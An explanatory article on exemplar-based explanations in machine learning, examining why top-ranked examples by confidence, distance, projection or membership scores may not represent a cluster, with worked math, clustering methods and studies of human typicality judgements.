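# Exemplar-based explanations: when top-ranked examples are taken to represent a whole cluster

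## What it means to explain a cluster by examples

An exemplar-based explanation describes a category by showing some of the items in it. Machine-learning models and clustering algorithms sort photographs, documents and sentences into groups, but they rarely define those groups, and the sorting rule may depend on millions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Developers therefore show people a few members of a group instead. This practice is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of models understandable to humans. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys the methods that use real items, usually from the model's training data. It leaves out artificially generated items because generators of images and other complex data often fail to produce plausible ones.

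Many of these explanations show the items that rank highest by some score, and people tend to read those items as typical of the whole cluster. That reading is sometimes correct, but it rests on several assumptions, each of which can fail.

### Three cases

QuickDraw is an online platform where a person sketches an object and a neural network guesses what it is. In *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) gave 1,150 QuickDraw users explanations made of drawings from the network's training set. One kind, which they call normative, shows drawings of the object the user meant to draw. A user whose cup went unrecognised sees other people's drawings of cups and can work out what a cup usually looks like in the training data.

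In an older case, Hearst and Pedersen (1996) evaluated Scatter/Gather, a tool that sorts search results into clusters by topic and summarises each cluster with characteristic words and several typical titles. Users read the summaries and choose which clusters to examine further. A user who finds the titles irrelevant passes over every document in the cluster. BERTopic, a current programming library that finds topics in large sets of documents, similarly stores "representative documents" for each topic. When a language model writes the topic's label, the library by default gives it the four documents that match the topic best.

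Researchers also use examples to study units inside a network, which are internal quantities that are high for some inputs and at or near zero for most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted millions of such units, which they call features, from Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They illustrated each feature they discussed with "representative examples from the top 20 text inputs", ranked by how strongly the input activates the feature. For one feature, the excerpts all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all references to the bridge, but its weaker ones also include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments, which the top 20 don't show. However, Templeton and colleagues also linked each feature to a larger random sample of its activations.

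Researchers also use top-ranked examples to explain image models. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) shows a unit's three most activating images beside candidate labels. In one case, "pool table" looked like a reasonable first label until further testing showed that the unit responds more strongly to weightlifting.

### Why use examples at all

People can take in examples quickly and without knowing anything about the model. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, imagine someone who has just received a billion images and wants to know what the data are like, and the obvious first answer is to show a few of them. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that examples also work with every type of model, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes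 exemplars as highly intuitive and accessible.

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue for using examples to explain tabular data, such as loan applications or medical records. The usual explanation lists the importance of each column as a number. Lay users have to understand the mathematics behind these numbers and weigh dozens of them against each other, whereas a familiar-looking case lets them check plausibility quickly. Karolczak and Stefanowski base this argument on psychology rather than a new experiment, and they concede that nobody can take in a row of 500 columns at a glance. Examples help only when people can make sense of the items themselves.

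### The terms

A cluster is any group of items that a model or algorithm puts together, such as the images that a classifier assigns to one class, the documents in one text cluster, or the inputs that activate one unit. Membership depends on the model's assignment, even when that assignment is wrong, so a wolf that a classifier labels as a husky belongs to its husky cluster. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) follows this rule, deriving six prototypes for a class from up to 60 images that the model assigns to it. The method ignores the correct labels because leaving out the mistakes could hide why the model fails.

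A membership score is any number a model uses to rank how strongly items belong to a cluster, such as a classifier's probability, a document's closeness to the centre of its group, or a unit's activation. The boundary is where, in the space of inputs, the model stops assigning items to the cluster. A classifier already includes this boundary for a class, but someone may have to choose it for a unit. Rounding weak activations down to zero, for example, moves the boundary, and Templeton and colleagues mention that it can make a feature more specific with little loss of accuracy.

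An exemplar is an actual item shown to a person as part of the explanation. A prototype is an item, or a list of numbers the model has learned, chosen to represent the centre or a common form of the cluster. The reference entry *Prototypes* treats the two words as synonyms, however, and Karolczak and Stefanowski use "prototype" for both whole items and characteristic parts of items. The distinction matters because an exemplar can be shown because of its score alone, without anyone having checked that it represents any other item.

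*Explainable Clustering via Exemplars* (2022) sets a stricter standard. An exemplar $e$ explains an item $x$ only if the distance between them is at most a fixed value $\epsilon$, or $d(e,x) \le \epsilon$. Explaining a cluster requires enough exemplars that every member is within $\epsilon$ of at least one. A larger $\epsilon$ allows fewer exemplars but a looser cluster. Exemplars chosen this way differ considerably from the cluster's centre. Unlike an ordinary list of top-ranked items, they also come with a definite statement of what they cover.

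A criticism is an item that appears in the explanation because the prototypes represent it badly. Kim and colleagues proposed showing criticisms next to prototypes because they thought prototypes alone rarely convey the gist of complex data.

### One prediction or a whole category

The same picture can help explain either one decision of a model or the model's general behaviour. Researchers call the first kind of explanation local and the second global. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) gives a simple local case, in which a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 because it lies close to a prototypical 3 from the training set. When the network is unsure about a 9, the explanation would include prototypes of both 4 and 9, which are easy to confuse. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) summarises the local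 message as "you were classified like these cases". In the slides of Karolczak (2025), the global message concerns "what each class looks like to the model".

*EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, makes a related distinction between similar and typical examples. A similar example shares the features of the item being explained, even if the model's prediction for it is different. A typical example only has to share the item's prediction. For a diagnosis of diabetes, it could be a patient with high blood sugar and an abnormal result on the standard long-term test.

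A person who receives a local explanation can see both the new digit and the old 3, and can judge how alike they are. A global explanation concerns thousands of items that the person can't see. It is also easy to start treating a local explanation as a global one, so that a 3 shown to justify one decision soon becomes the reader's idea of what the network accepts as a 3.

### From the examples to the cluster

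*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states the inference in mathematical form. Suppose that an algorithm divides all possible inputs into separate clusters $C_1, \ldots, C_n$, and that each cluster has a representative $\mu_i$. The explanation then replaces the model $f$ with a simpler function:

$$\hat{f}(x) = f(\mu_i) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } C_i$$

The simpler function treats every member of a cluster the way the model treats the representative, so its value can jump at the cluster's boundary. Readers of exemplars similarly extend what they see in a few examples to the whole cluster, and so do the builders of automated tools. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), the instructions for an AI agent that investigates image classifiers base the conclusion that a result "represents the typical behavior of the classifier on real images"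 on the size of an image collection.

The inference has four steps, and a different kind of failure belongs to each.

1. The items shown have the highest membership scores. The failure here is one of selection: higher-scoring items exist, and the reader does not see them. "Highest" can only mean highest in the collection that somebody searched. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) takes the ten sentences that most activate each feature of a language model, and draws on four different text collections, so the same feature can come with four different lists. Some features have fewer than ten activating sentences in a collection, and their "top" list then contains every member that the search found, the weakest included. Other methods do not show the top at all. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes one that stores a feature's 1,000 strongest activations and picks 15 of them at random, which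 leaves the single strongest input a 1.5% chance of appearing.

2. The items with the highest scores are the most typical. This is a matter of measurement, and it fails when the score tracks something other than closeness to what is common in the cluster. Take a spam filter. Its highest-scoring messages may combine a lottery prize, a miracle cure and a row of exclamation marks, while most spam has only one of these. Such messages are extreme, and few others look like them. Closeness to a centre can mislead too: if a text cluster has a curved or stretched shape, its average position may fall among documents on another topic, or where there is no topic at all. Templeton and colleagues leave open what activation strength measures in their features. It could reflect how central an example is to the concept, but it could also reflect how likely the concept is to be present, or flaws in the method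 that extracted the feature. Only the first of these would support the step.

3. Typical items together represent the cluster. A representative set has the variety and the proportions of the whole, and a set can lack both even if every item in it is typical. The failure is one of coverage. If nine tenths of the filter's spam consists of prize offers and one tenth of fake delivery notices, then ten ordinary prize offers are all typical, and the delivery notices are missing. Where the items are people, the missing tenth may be a social group. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that prototypes drawn mainly from a majority may tell members of a minority little about their own treatment.

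4. What holds of the typical items holds up to the boundary. Here the reader extrapolates, and the extrapolation can fail even after a perfect selection. Examples from the middle of a cluster show where its members are plentiful, but not how far it extends. Karolczak and Stefanowski accordingly give the two jobs to different tools. Prototypes show the dense regions, and counterfactuals, which are inputs changed just enough to alter the model's decision, probe the boundary. Examples also leave it uncertain which of their shared properties matters to the model. Poché and colleagues describe two similar items that are both red and round: a person may think that the colour counts, while the model relies on the shape.

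If any step fails, the conclusion is unsupported, but it may still be true. When nearly all the members of a cluster are alike, even carelessly chosen examples represent it fairly. But the examples look equally convincing whether the cluster is uniform or varied.

### Two ways to be wrong

Let $C$ be the set of items the model assigns to the cluster, and $R$ the set a reader believes to be in it after seeing the examples. The reader can leave out unlike members, which are in $C$ but do not resemble the examples, and can wrongly include lookalike non-members, which resemble the examples but are not in $C$. The first group makes up the items in $C$ but not $R$, and the second makes up those in $R$ but not $C$.

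A spam folder can illustrate both errors. Suppose the messages at the top of the folder are all prize offers. The owner may conclude that the filter removes only prize offers, and so never look there for a dentist's appointment reminder, an unlike member that the filter has also removed. The owner may also assume that the filter stops everything that looks like a prize offer, and so take one that reaches the inbox, a lookalike non-member, to be genuine.

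Researchers who label the features of language models test for the same two things. *DECODE* (2026) counts a feature as well explained only if the explanation fits all the examples that activate the feature and clearly separates them from those that do not. Templeton and colleagues use the terms specificity and sensitivity. A feature is specific if the concept in its label is reliably present whenever the feature is active, so a feature with low specificity has many members that don't fit its label. It is sensitive if it reliably responds to text that fits the label, so a feature with low sensitivity has many non-members that do fit. They found sensitivity harder to measure because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias.

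A careful reader could also discover the two errors in different ways. Members unlike the top examples may turn up further down the ranking. Lookalike non-members are absent from the cluster, so somebody has to collect or write items that fit the supposed pattern and run the model on them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports such a test on a unit that an earlier method had labelled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit the label failed to activate the unit, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

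## What a membership or confidence score measures

Step 2 of the inference is the assumption that the highest-scoring items are the most typical. Whether they are depends on the formula used to calculate the score, and common formulas can rank quite different items highest.

Comparing them requires a separate measure of typicality. A convenient one is density, meaning how common items like a given one are within the cluster. People's own sense of what is typical draws on more than frequency, but an item with almost no neighbours in its cluster is a poor candidate on any account. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, use density in this way. They define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

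$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

where $P(x \mid y)$ is the density of $x$ among the items of class $y$. A high value means that $x$ is rare in every class.

### Four kinds of score

Many clustering methods score an item by its distance to a centre, usually the average of the cluster's members. Others use local density, which they may measure, for example, by the distance from the item to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A short distance means a crowded neighbourhood.

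A classifier's probabilities measure how well each class fits an item relative to the other classes. A neural network produces a logit $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. An item can reach the top of a ranking by confidence because the other classes fit it very badly, even if the predicted class doesn't fit it well.

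A projection on a direction is a weighted sum of an item's features. Each logit of a linear classifier is a projection, and the activation of a unit in a language model is often close to being a projection. A projection has no natural maximum, so the top item is whichever one lies furthest along the direction.

| Score | Formula | Top-ranked item |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a centre $c$ | $-\lVert x - c \rVert$ | The item nearest the average |
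| Local density | $1/r_k(x)$, where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th neighbour | The item in the most crowded spot |
| Relative probability | $e^{f_k(x)} / \sum_r e^{f_r(x)}$ | The item that the other classes fit worst by comparison |
| Projection on a direction $w$ | $w \cdot x + b$ | The most extreme item |

Different scores can rank different members of the same cluster first. In a cluster with members at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 5 and 9, the average is 4.06, so a score based on distance from the centre ranks 5 first. A score based on density ranks 2.1 first. A projection that increases with the number ranks 9 first, and so does a simple classifier whose other class lies around zero. Of these three top-ranked members, only 2.1 resembles most of the cluster.

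Another problem with distance to the centre is that when items have many features, even the closest members can be far away. Suppose a cluster has 100 independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1. Most members then lie about 10 units from the centre, and even the nearest of a thousand is almost 8 units away. Hardly any member is much closer than that, because it would have to be near the average on almost every feature at once.

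### Confidence and density in a classifier

Suppose that a classifier separates two equally common classes, and that a single number $x$ describes each item. Values in the lower class follow a normal distribution centred at −1, values in the upper class follow one centred at +1, and both have variance 1. The correct probability that an item belongs to the upper class is

$$P(\text{upper} \mid x) = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2} + e^{-(x+1)^2/2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2x}}$$

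This gives 0.88 at $x = 1$, the most common value in the upper class, and 0.9997 at $x = 4$. But items at 4 are about 90 times ($e^{9/2}$) rarer in the upper class than items at 1. Even items at 0, where the classifier scores both classes equally, are about 55 times as common in the upper class as items at 4.

An item at 4 almost certainly belongs to the upper class, because the lower class produces such values even more rarely than the upper class does. The classifier's score of 0.9997 is therefore correct, but it doesn't measure how common the item is.

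A developer who searches a larger collection for better examples finds even less typical ones. Among 1,000 items from the upper class, the ten with the highest confidence would have values above roughly 3.3. Among a million, the top ten would have values above roughly 5.3.

Bayes' rule shows where the discrepancy comes from:

$$\log P(k \mid x) = \log p(x \mid k) + \log P(k) - \log p(x)$$

The first term on the right is the density within class $k$, which is the typicality a reader cares about. The last term subtracts the density of $x$ across all classes, so an item that is rare in class $k$ can still score highly if it is even rarer in the other classes.

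*ETran* (2023) derives a similar equation for neural networks, in which log confidence equals $-\log p(x)$ plus the largest logit and a constant, where $p(x)$ is a density the method infers from the logits. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit, which raises confidence, and a higher density, which lowers it. The balance between these effects varies from input to input, so confidence may rise with density on one dataset but not on another.

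Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 10 and 2 give the same confidence, 0.9997, as logits of 1 and −7. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares an image similar to its network's training data with an unrelated image from a house-number dataset. The network's confidence was 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the house number. The paper proposes replacing confidence with the energy score $E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which keeps the overall level. The energy score was −11.19 for the familiar image and −7.11 for the house number, a much clearer difference.

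### Evidence that confidence does track typicality

Some researchers nonetheless use confidence to find typical items. *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality* (2023) compares its method with several baselines, including confidence, on the intuition that a model should be confident about prototypical examples.

There is fairly good evidence for that intuition. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) ranked images by five measures of how well a dataset represents them. One was the average confidence of many models of different sizes, trained on different parts of the data. The others were how much an image must change before the model reclassifies it, how stable its prediction is when the model is retrained, how far different models agree on it, and whether models still classify it correctly when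 their training hides the influence of individual examples. The five rankings correlated strongly on four standard image datasets.

Carlini and colleagues also showed 400 online workers grids of nine random images from one class and asked some to pick the best example and others the worst. The workers mostly chose highly ranked images as best and low-ranked ones as worst. In a side study, however, 50 workers who saw identical grids agreed on the worst image 80% of the time but on the best only 27% of the time; random choice would give 11%. The human evidence is therefore weaker for the top of the ranking, where exemplars come from, than for the bottom.

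Carlini and colleagues also looked for images on which the measures disagreed. In the "shirt" class of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, the models were very confident about some images that looked like dresses or shorts, while other measures ranked the same images as outliers. Carlini and colleagues call these memorised exceptions, because a model can only become confident about them by learning them individually. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, models give most images a probability of at least 0.999, including mislabelled ones, so the order at the top of a confidence ranking depends on differences after the third decimal place.

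Even when confidence correlates strongly with typicality across a whole dataset, the ten highest-scoring images can be unusual. Much of the correlation comes from blurred or mislabelled images scoring lower than clear ones, which doesn't prevent unusual images from scoring highest.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat confidence and typicality as separate quantities and give examples of every combination. A toy hog can receive high confidence although the training data contain nothing like it. A drawing that could count as either a hog or a comic book can be well represented in the data and still receive low confidence. When they grouped predictions by both quantities, predictions were less accurate for atypical inputs than for typical ones at the same level of confidence. So a highly ranked item may also be more likely to belong to another class than its score suggests.

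The same separation appears in a simple mathematical model, where confidence depends only on an item's projection onto one direction, while atypicality depends on its distance from the average in all directions. Two items with equal confidence can therefore differ greatly in how typical they are.

### High confidence far from all data

In the example with two normal distributions, confidence at $x = 4$ was correct, but neural networks can also be confident about inputs that belong to no class. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a large family of networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input on unchanged. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input.

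The proof starts with any input $x$ and multiplies it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There the gap between the largest logit and each of the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

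This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in a region. The energy score has the same problem. Low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input, but energy falls without limit wherever the largest logit grows without limit.

Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to scale up the pixel values in images of random noise before a network was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, and between 8 and 28 for networks trained on three other datasets. The scaled images are no longer valid, since pixel values have a fixed range, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply within that range. But when Hein and colleagues forced the values back into the range, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

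Ordinary noise disrupted the rankings less. A network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, averaged 0.95 confidence on new photographs of the same kind and 0.83 on noise. For the MNIST network, the averages were 0.99 and 0.46. When Hein and colleagues adjusted the noise to raise the confidence, a genuine CIFAR-10 photograph outranked a noise image in only about 3.5% of pairs, so a list of the highest-confidence items would have consisted largely of noise.

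Exemplars normally come from a collection of real items, which contains no specially adjusted noise. The theorem therefore matters mainly for collections that nobody has cleaned, such as pages or pictures gathered from the web. Even a few corrupted or irrelevant items can matter there, because they may be the ones with the highest scores.

The softmax function alone does not cause the problem. Hein and colleagues analysed radial basis function networks, in which each training item contributes to the logits only near itself. Every logit therefore approaches zero far from all the data, and confidence falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes. They also trained ReLU networks to give low confidence on noise. This raised the necessary scaling factor from 1.5 to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ for MNIST but did not change it for CIFAR-100.

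Later work has extended the result and found methods that avoid the problem. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this prevents confidence in the original classes from becoming arbitrarily high. *PRESCRIBE* (2025) restates a proof about NatPN, a method that estimates the density of a network's internal features. The proof shows that, under mild conditions, the evidence NatPN computes for its predictions falls to zero far from the training data.

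The problem can also arise when only part of an input is extreme. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where a single component grows, such as the time at which a model predicts a patient's condition. The limiting behaviour already appeared a few years beyond the observed time points. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the mathematics does not automatically carry over to networks with smoother units than ReLU. They measured a network built from GELU, a common smooth unit, and its output diverged on both sides of the data, although the shape of a single unit suggests it should flatten on one side. This result concerns extrapolation in general, so it makes overconfidence in such networks plausible but does not prove it.

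Measuring density in a network's features tests whether an input produces unusual features, but an unfamiliar input can produce ordinary ones, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may ignore the background, so a cat on the moon could have the same features as a cat on a sofa. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also estimate atypicality from a network's features, so their estimates share this weakness.

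### Fuzzy membership and possibilistic typicality

Clustering algorithms have their own version of the difference between relative probability and typicality. Fuzzy c-means, a widely used method, gives every item a share in every cluster, and the shares of each item sum to one. The membership of item $x$ in cluster $i$ is

$$u_i(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_k \left( d_i / d_k \right)^{2/(m-1)}}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from $x$ to the centre of cluster $i$, and $m$, which is greater than 1, controls how much the clusters overlap.

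Suppose two clusters have centres at 0 and 10, and $m = 2$. An item at 3.33 is half as far from the centre at 0 as from the centre at 10, so its membership in the cluster around 0 is $1/(1 + \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0.80$. An item at −10 is 10 units from the first centre and 20 from the second. The ratio is still one half, so its membership is also 0.80, even though it is three times as far from the centre at 0 as the first item is.

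The formula depends only on ratios of distances, so an item at −1,000, which is almost equally far from both centres in relative terms, has a membership of 0.505. Unlike a ReLU network, fuzzy c-means gives more equal memberships to items far from all the data. The top of the ranking is also correct, since an item exactly at a centre has a membership of 1. Errors appear further down. The two positions with a membership of 0.99 are 0.91 and −1.11, which are almost the same distance from the centre. The two with a membership of 0.80 are 3.33 and −10, so one is three times as far from the centre as the other.

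Keller and Krishnapuram object in *Possibilistic Clustering for Shape Recognition* that these memberships do not match an intuitive idea of typicality. They argue that membership in a cluster should depend only on the distance to that cluster's prototype, not on where the other clusters are. For this reason, Krishnapuram and Keller (1993) had recast the problem in terms of possibility theory in *A possibilistic approach to clustering*, dropping the rule that memberships sum to one.

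Without that rule, an algorithm that only tries to keep members close to their centres could reach a perfect result by setting every membership to zero. The possibilistic method prevents this with a penalty for low memberships. For each item and cluster, it minimises

$$u^m d^2 + \eta (1-u)^m$$

where $\eta$ is a scale parameter for the cluster. With $m = 2$, setting the derivative to zero gives $u d^2 = \eta (1-u)$, and therefore

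$$u = \frac{1}{1 + d^2/\eta}$$

Membership is 0.5 where $d^2 = \eta$. With $\eta = 4$, this happens 2 units from the centre. The item at 3.33 then has a typicality of 0.26, and the item at −10 has one of 0.04. An item halfway between the centres shows that the order can change as well:

| Item | Distance to the centre at 0 | Fuzzy membership | Possibilistic typicality ($\eta = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
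| 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| −10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

Fuzzy membership ranks the item at −10 above the item at 5 because the latter is equally close to both clusters, while possibilistic typicality ranks the item at 5 higher because it is nearer to this cluster's center. Typicality scores depend on $\eta$. With $\eta = 100$, the items at 3.33 and −10 would score 0.90 and 0.50, but their order would stay the same. Keller and Krishnapuram recommend setting $\eta$ to the average squared distance within the cluster, weighted by membership, and report that the final clusters change little even if $\eta$ is off by a factor of ten.

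MathWorks' *Cluster Data Using Possibilistic FCM Clustering*, a worked example for the company's 2026 software, compares fuzzy and possibilistic memberships on 100 points that form three clusters with a few outliers. The outliers had fuzzy memberships of about 0.4 to 0.8 and pulled the centres towards them, because each centre is an average weighted by membership. Their possibilistic memberships were below 0.2, and one of the centres moved back by about a quarter of a unit. Outliers can therefore distort even a ranking by plain distance from the centre, because they can shift the centre itself.

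The possibilistic method is less reliable at finding clusters. In the MathWorks example, it produced three almost identical clusters from a random start and worked only after fuzzy c-means had supplied a starting point. Masulli and Rovetta (2005), in *Soft Transition from Probabilistic to Possibilistic Fuzzy Clustering*, explain that without the shared total, each cluster is fitted to a dense region separately, so several clusters can settle on the same one. They propose a method that moves gradually between the two kinds of membership.

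Ferraro and Giordani (2017), in *Possibilistic and fuzzy clustering methods for robust analysis of non-precise data*, regard fuzzy and possibilistic membership as complementary, because the first measures how clusters share an item and the second measures how typical the item is. This suggests using fuzzy memberships to form the clusters and possibilistic ones to choose the exemplars.

### Why one exemplar is not enough

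Possibilistic typicality still measures distance from a prototype, so curved or stretched clusters remain a problem when the prototype is a single point. Keller and Krishnapuram avoided this in their work on shapes by using a whole curve as the prototype, but that requires knowing roughly what shape to expect.

HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering algorithm, makes no such assumption. It connects points within a certain distance of each other and then gradually reduces that distance. Points in sparse areas drop out early, and a cluster may split into smaller ones. The algorithm records these events in a tree, along with the value $\lambda = 1/\text{distance}$ at which each occurs. The longer a point stays in its cluster as $\lambda$ rises, the higher its membership score.

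According to the documentation of hdbscan, a Python library that implements the algorithm, the points that persist longest form the "heart" of a cluster. The library takes the most persistent points from each of the final subclusters in the tree, called leaves, rather than from the cluster as a whole. Suppose that a cluster has one leaf whose core survives until $\lambda = 5$ and another whose core survives until $\lambda = 2.5$. A ranking of the whole cluster would start with points from the denser leaf and might show no others, while the library's rule includes points from both leaves.

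hdbscan's *API Reference* gives the shape of clusters as the reason for returning a list instead of a single exemplar. In the documentation's own example, two long clusters have exemplars at several places along their length. *Class Segmentation to Improve Fuzzy Prototype Construction* takes a similar approach to classes that contain very different kinds of items, dividing each class into subclasses and building a prototype for every one.

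The library can also compute a point's probability of belonging to each cluster. It combines the distance to the nearest exemplar with a measure based on the tree, because distance alone ignores the shape of a cluster and blurs the boundaries between neighbouring clusters. These probabilities initially sum to one even for a stray point, so the last step multiplies them by an estimate of whether the point belongs to any cluster. This correction is similar to Krishnapuram and Keller's, since it allows a point far from every cluster to have a low score for all of them. In hdbscan's soft clustering of a set of handwritten digits, only the cores of the clusters have high probabilities.

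### When score and typicality agree

Confidence agrees with typicality when other classes lie on every side. Suppose three equally common classes are centred at −2, 0 and 2, each with variance 1. Confidence in the middle class peaks at 0, its most common value, and falls in both directions, as the density does. That peak is only 0.79, while confidence in the outer classes approaches 1 at their outer extremes. High confidence therefore does not show that the top examples are typical. In this case, the class with the lowest maximum confidence has the most typical top examples.

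In the earlier two-class case, confidence and density both rise from the boundary at 0 to the most common value at 1. Beyond 1, where half of the upper class lies, confidence keeps rising but density falls. Most real classes probably also have a direction in which confidence can keep growing. A linear classifier with ten classes and nine or more features ordinarily leaves every class at least one. The top examples can still be typical if the collection contains few items far out in that direction.

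Distance to a centre measures typicality well when the cluster is a single, roughly round group, outliers have not shifted the centre, and the items don't have too many independent features. Local density works for more complicated shapes, but only if the features capture the differences that matter to the reader. A projection agrees with typicality only when most of the cluster lies near the top of the projection's range.

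Anyone with the scores can check for that last condition by comparing the exemplars with the rest of the cluster. For a classifier, it helps to compare the gaps between logits, because probabilities compress the differences at the top. In the two-class example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.9997 correspond to gaps of 2 and 8. Only about one in 740 members of the upper class has a gap of 8 or more.

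## Why people take top-ranked examples as typical

Readers of top-ranked examples usually don't know the formula behind the ranking, so they have to rely on what they know about categories and about how people choose examples. In everyday life, the items that most clearly belong to a category are usually typical of it, and a person who offers examples usually wants to give a fair idea of the whole. Both expectations can be wrong when a model does the ranking.

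### Good and bad examples of everyday categories

People agree that a chair is a better example of furniture than a radio. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tried to explain why. They challenged the view, long held by philosophers and psychologists, that a category has a definition and that everything meeting it is an equally good member. They started from Wittgenstein's idea that things with the same name may have no single feature in common and may only resemble each other in overlapping ways, like four items with the features AB, BC, CD and DE. They predicted that the best examples of a category would be the items that share the most features with its other members.

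In their first experiment, Rosch and Mervis chose 20 items from each of six categories and asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each. They gave each attribute a weight from 1 to 20, equal to the number of items in its category that had it. An item's family-resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. Rosch had already collected ratings of how well each item fitted people's idea of the category. The scores and the ratings put the items in almost the same order, with correlations ranging from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

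Two of the six categories had no attribute that all 20 items shared, and the other four had only one each. But when Rosch and Mervis told people about this result, they generally insisted that the members must have many attributes in common, even though they couldn't name any without counterexamples. Rosch and Mervis looked for the reason by counting the attributes that the best and worst examples shared:

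| Category | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 36 | 2 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Weapon | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 3 | 0 |

In Rosch and Mervis's study, the five most typical vehicles were the car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train. A person who thinks of these on hearing "vehicle" will conclude that vehicles have a lot in common, which Rosch and Mervis call an "illusion of common elements". A list of top-ranked examples can create the same illusion, and there it is harder to correct. Anyone can think of a sled or an elevator after a moment, but someone who sees only a model's top examples can't recall the other members of the cluster.

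Rosch and Mervis also found that more typical items tend to share fewer attributes with neighbouring categories. Among 15 pictures of cars, the ones people rated more typical had less in common with trucks, buses and motorcycles, with a correlation of −0.86. For chairs, compared with sofas, stools and cushions, the correlation was −0.67. In everyday categories, the items that are hardest to confuse with other categories therefore also tend to be the most central. People have little reason to distinguish the two properties until they meet a classifier that is most confident about examples that are rare even within their own class.

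An item can seem typical of its category because it differs from another category, even if it is no more central than the rest. Rosch and Mervis showed this with made-up categories of letter strings. Every string in one category had the same amount in common with the rest of that category, but some also shared letters with a second category. Students who had learned to tell the two categories apart gave the strings with the least overlap between categories an average typicality rating of 5.3, and those with the most overlap 1.8. People's sense of typicality therefore includes something similar to a classifier's confidence.

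People agree much less about where a category ends than about its best examples. In an experiment from *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged twice whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about items such as bookends and often changed their answers between sessions. So people who know a category's best examples well may still be unsure of its boundary.

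### Ideals as well as averages

How often people come across an item has only a limited effect on how typical it seems. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives the example of rugs and tables. Its author sees them equally often, but tables are much more typical furniture.

How typical an item seems can depend more on its closeness to an ideal than on its closeness to the average. Lawrence Barsalou (1985) studied categories that people form for a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet. The ideal diet food has no calories, although very few foods have none. He found that typicality in these categories depended on how close an item was to the ideal, and that closeness to the average didn't predict it. In ordinary categories such as birds and furniture, both mattered.

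The top-ranked item of a projection is an extreme, and an ideal often is too. The earlier spam message that combines several tricks is close to an ideal of spam, and someone could reasonably call it typical in that sense. They would be wrong only if they concluded that most spam looks like it. Readers can easily make this mistake when a caption says "typical examples", because "typical" can mean either close to an ideal or common.

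### Prototypes and remembered examples

Psychologists have long disagreed about what people store in memory when they learn a category. According to prototype theory, they form a summary of its frequent or average features and assign a new item to the category with the closest summary. According to exemplar theory, they remember individual members and compare the new item with all of them, giving more weight to the ones it resembles. An exemplar here is any remembered member, even if nobody chose it as an example.

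*Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) describes prototype and exemplar theories as two ways of estimating an item's density within a category. A prototype model assumes a distribution of a fixed shape, such as a normal distribution, with the prototype as its mean. An exemplar model adds up many small distributions, one around each remembered member.

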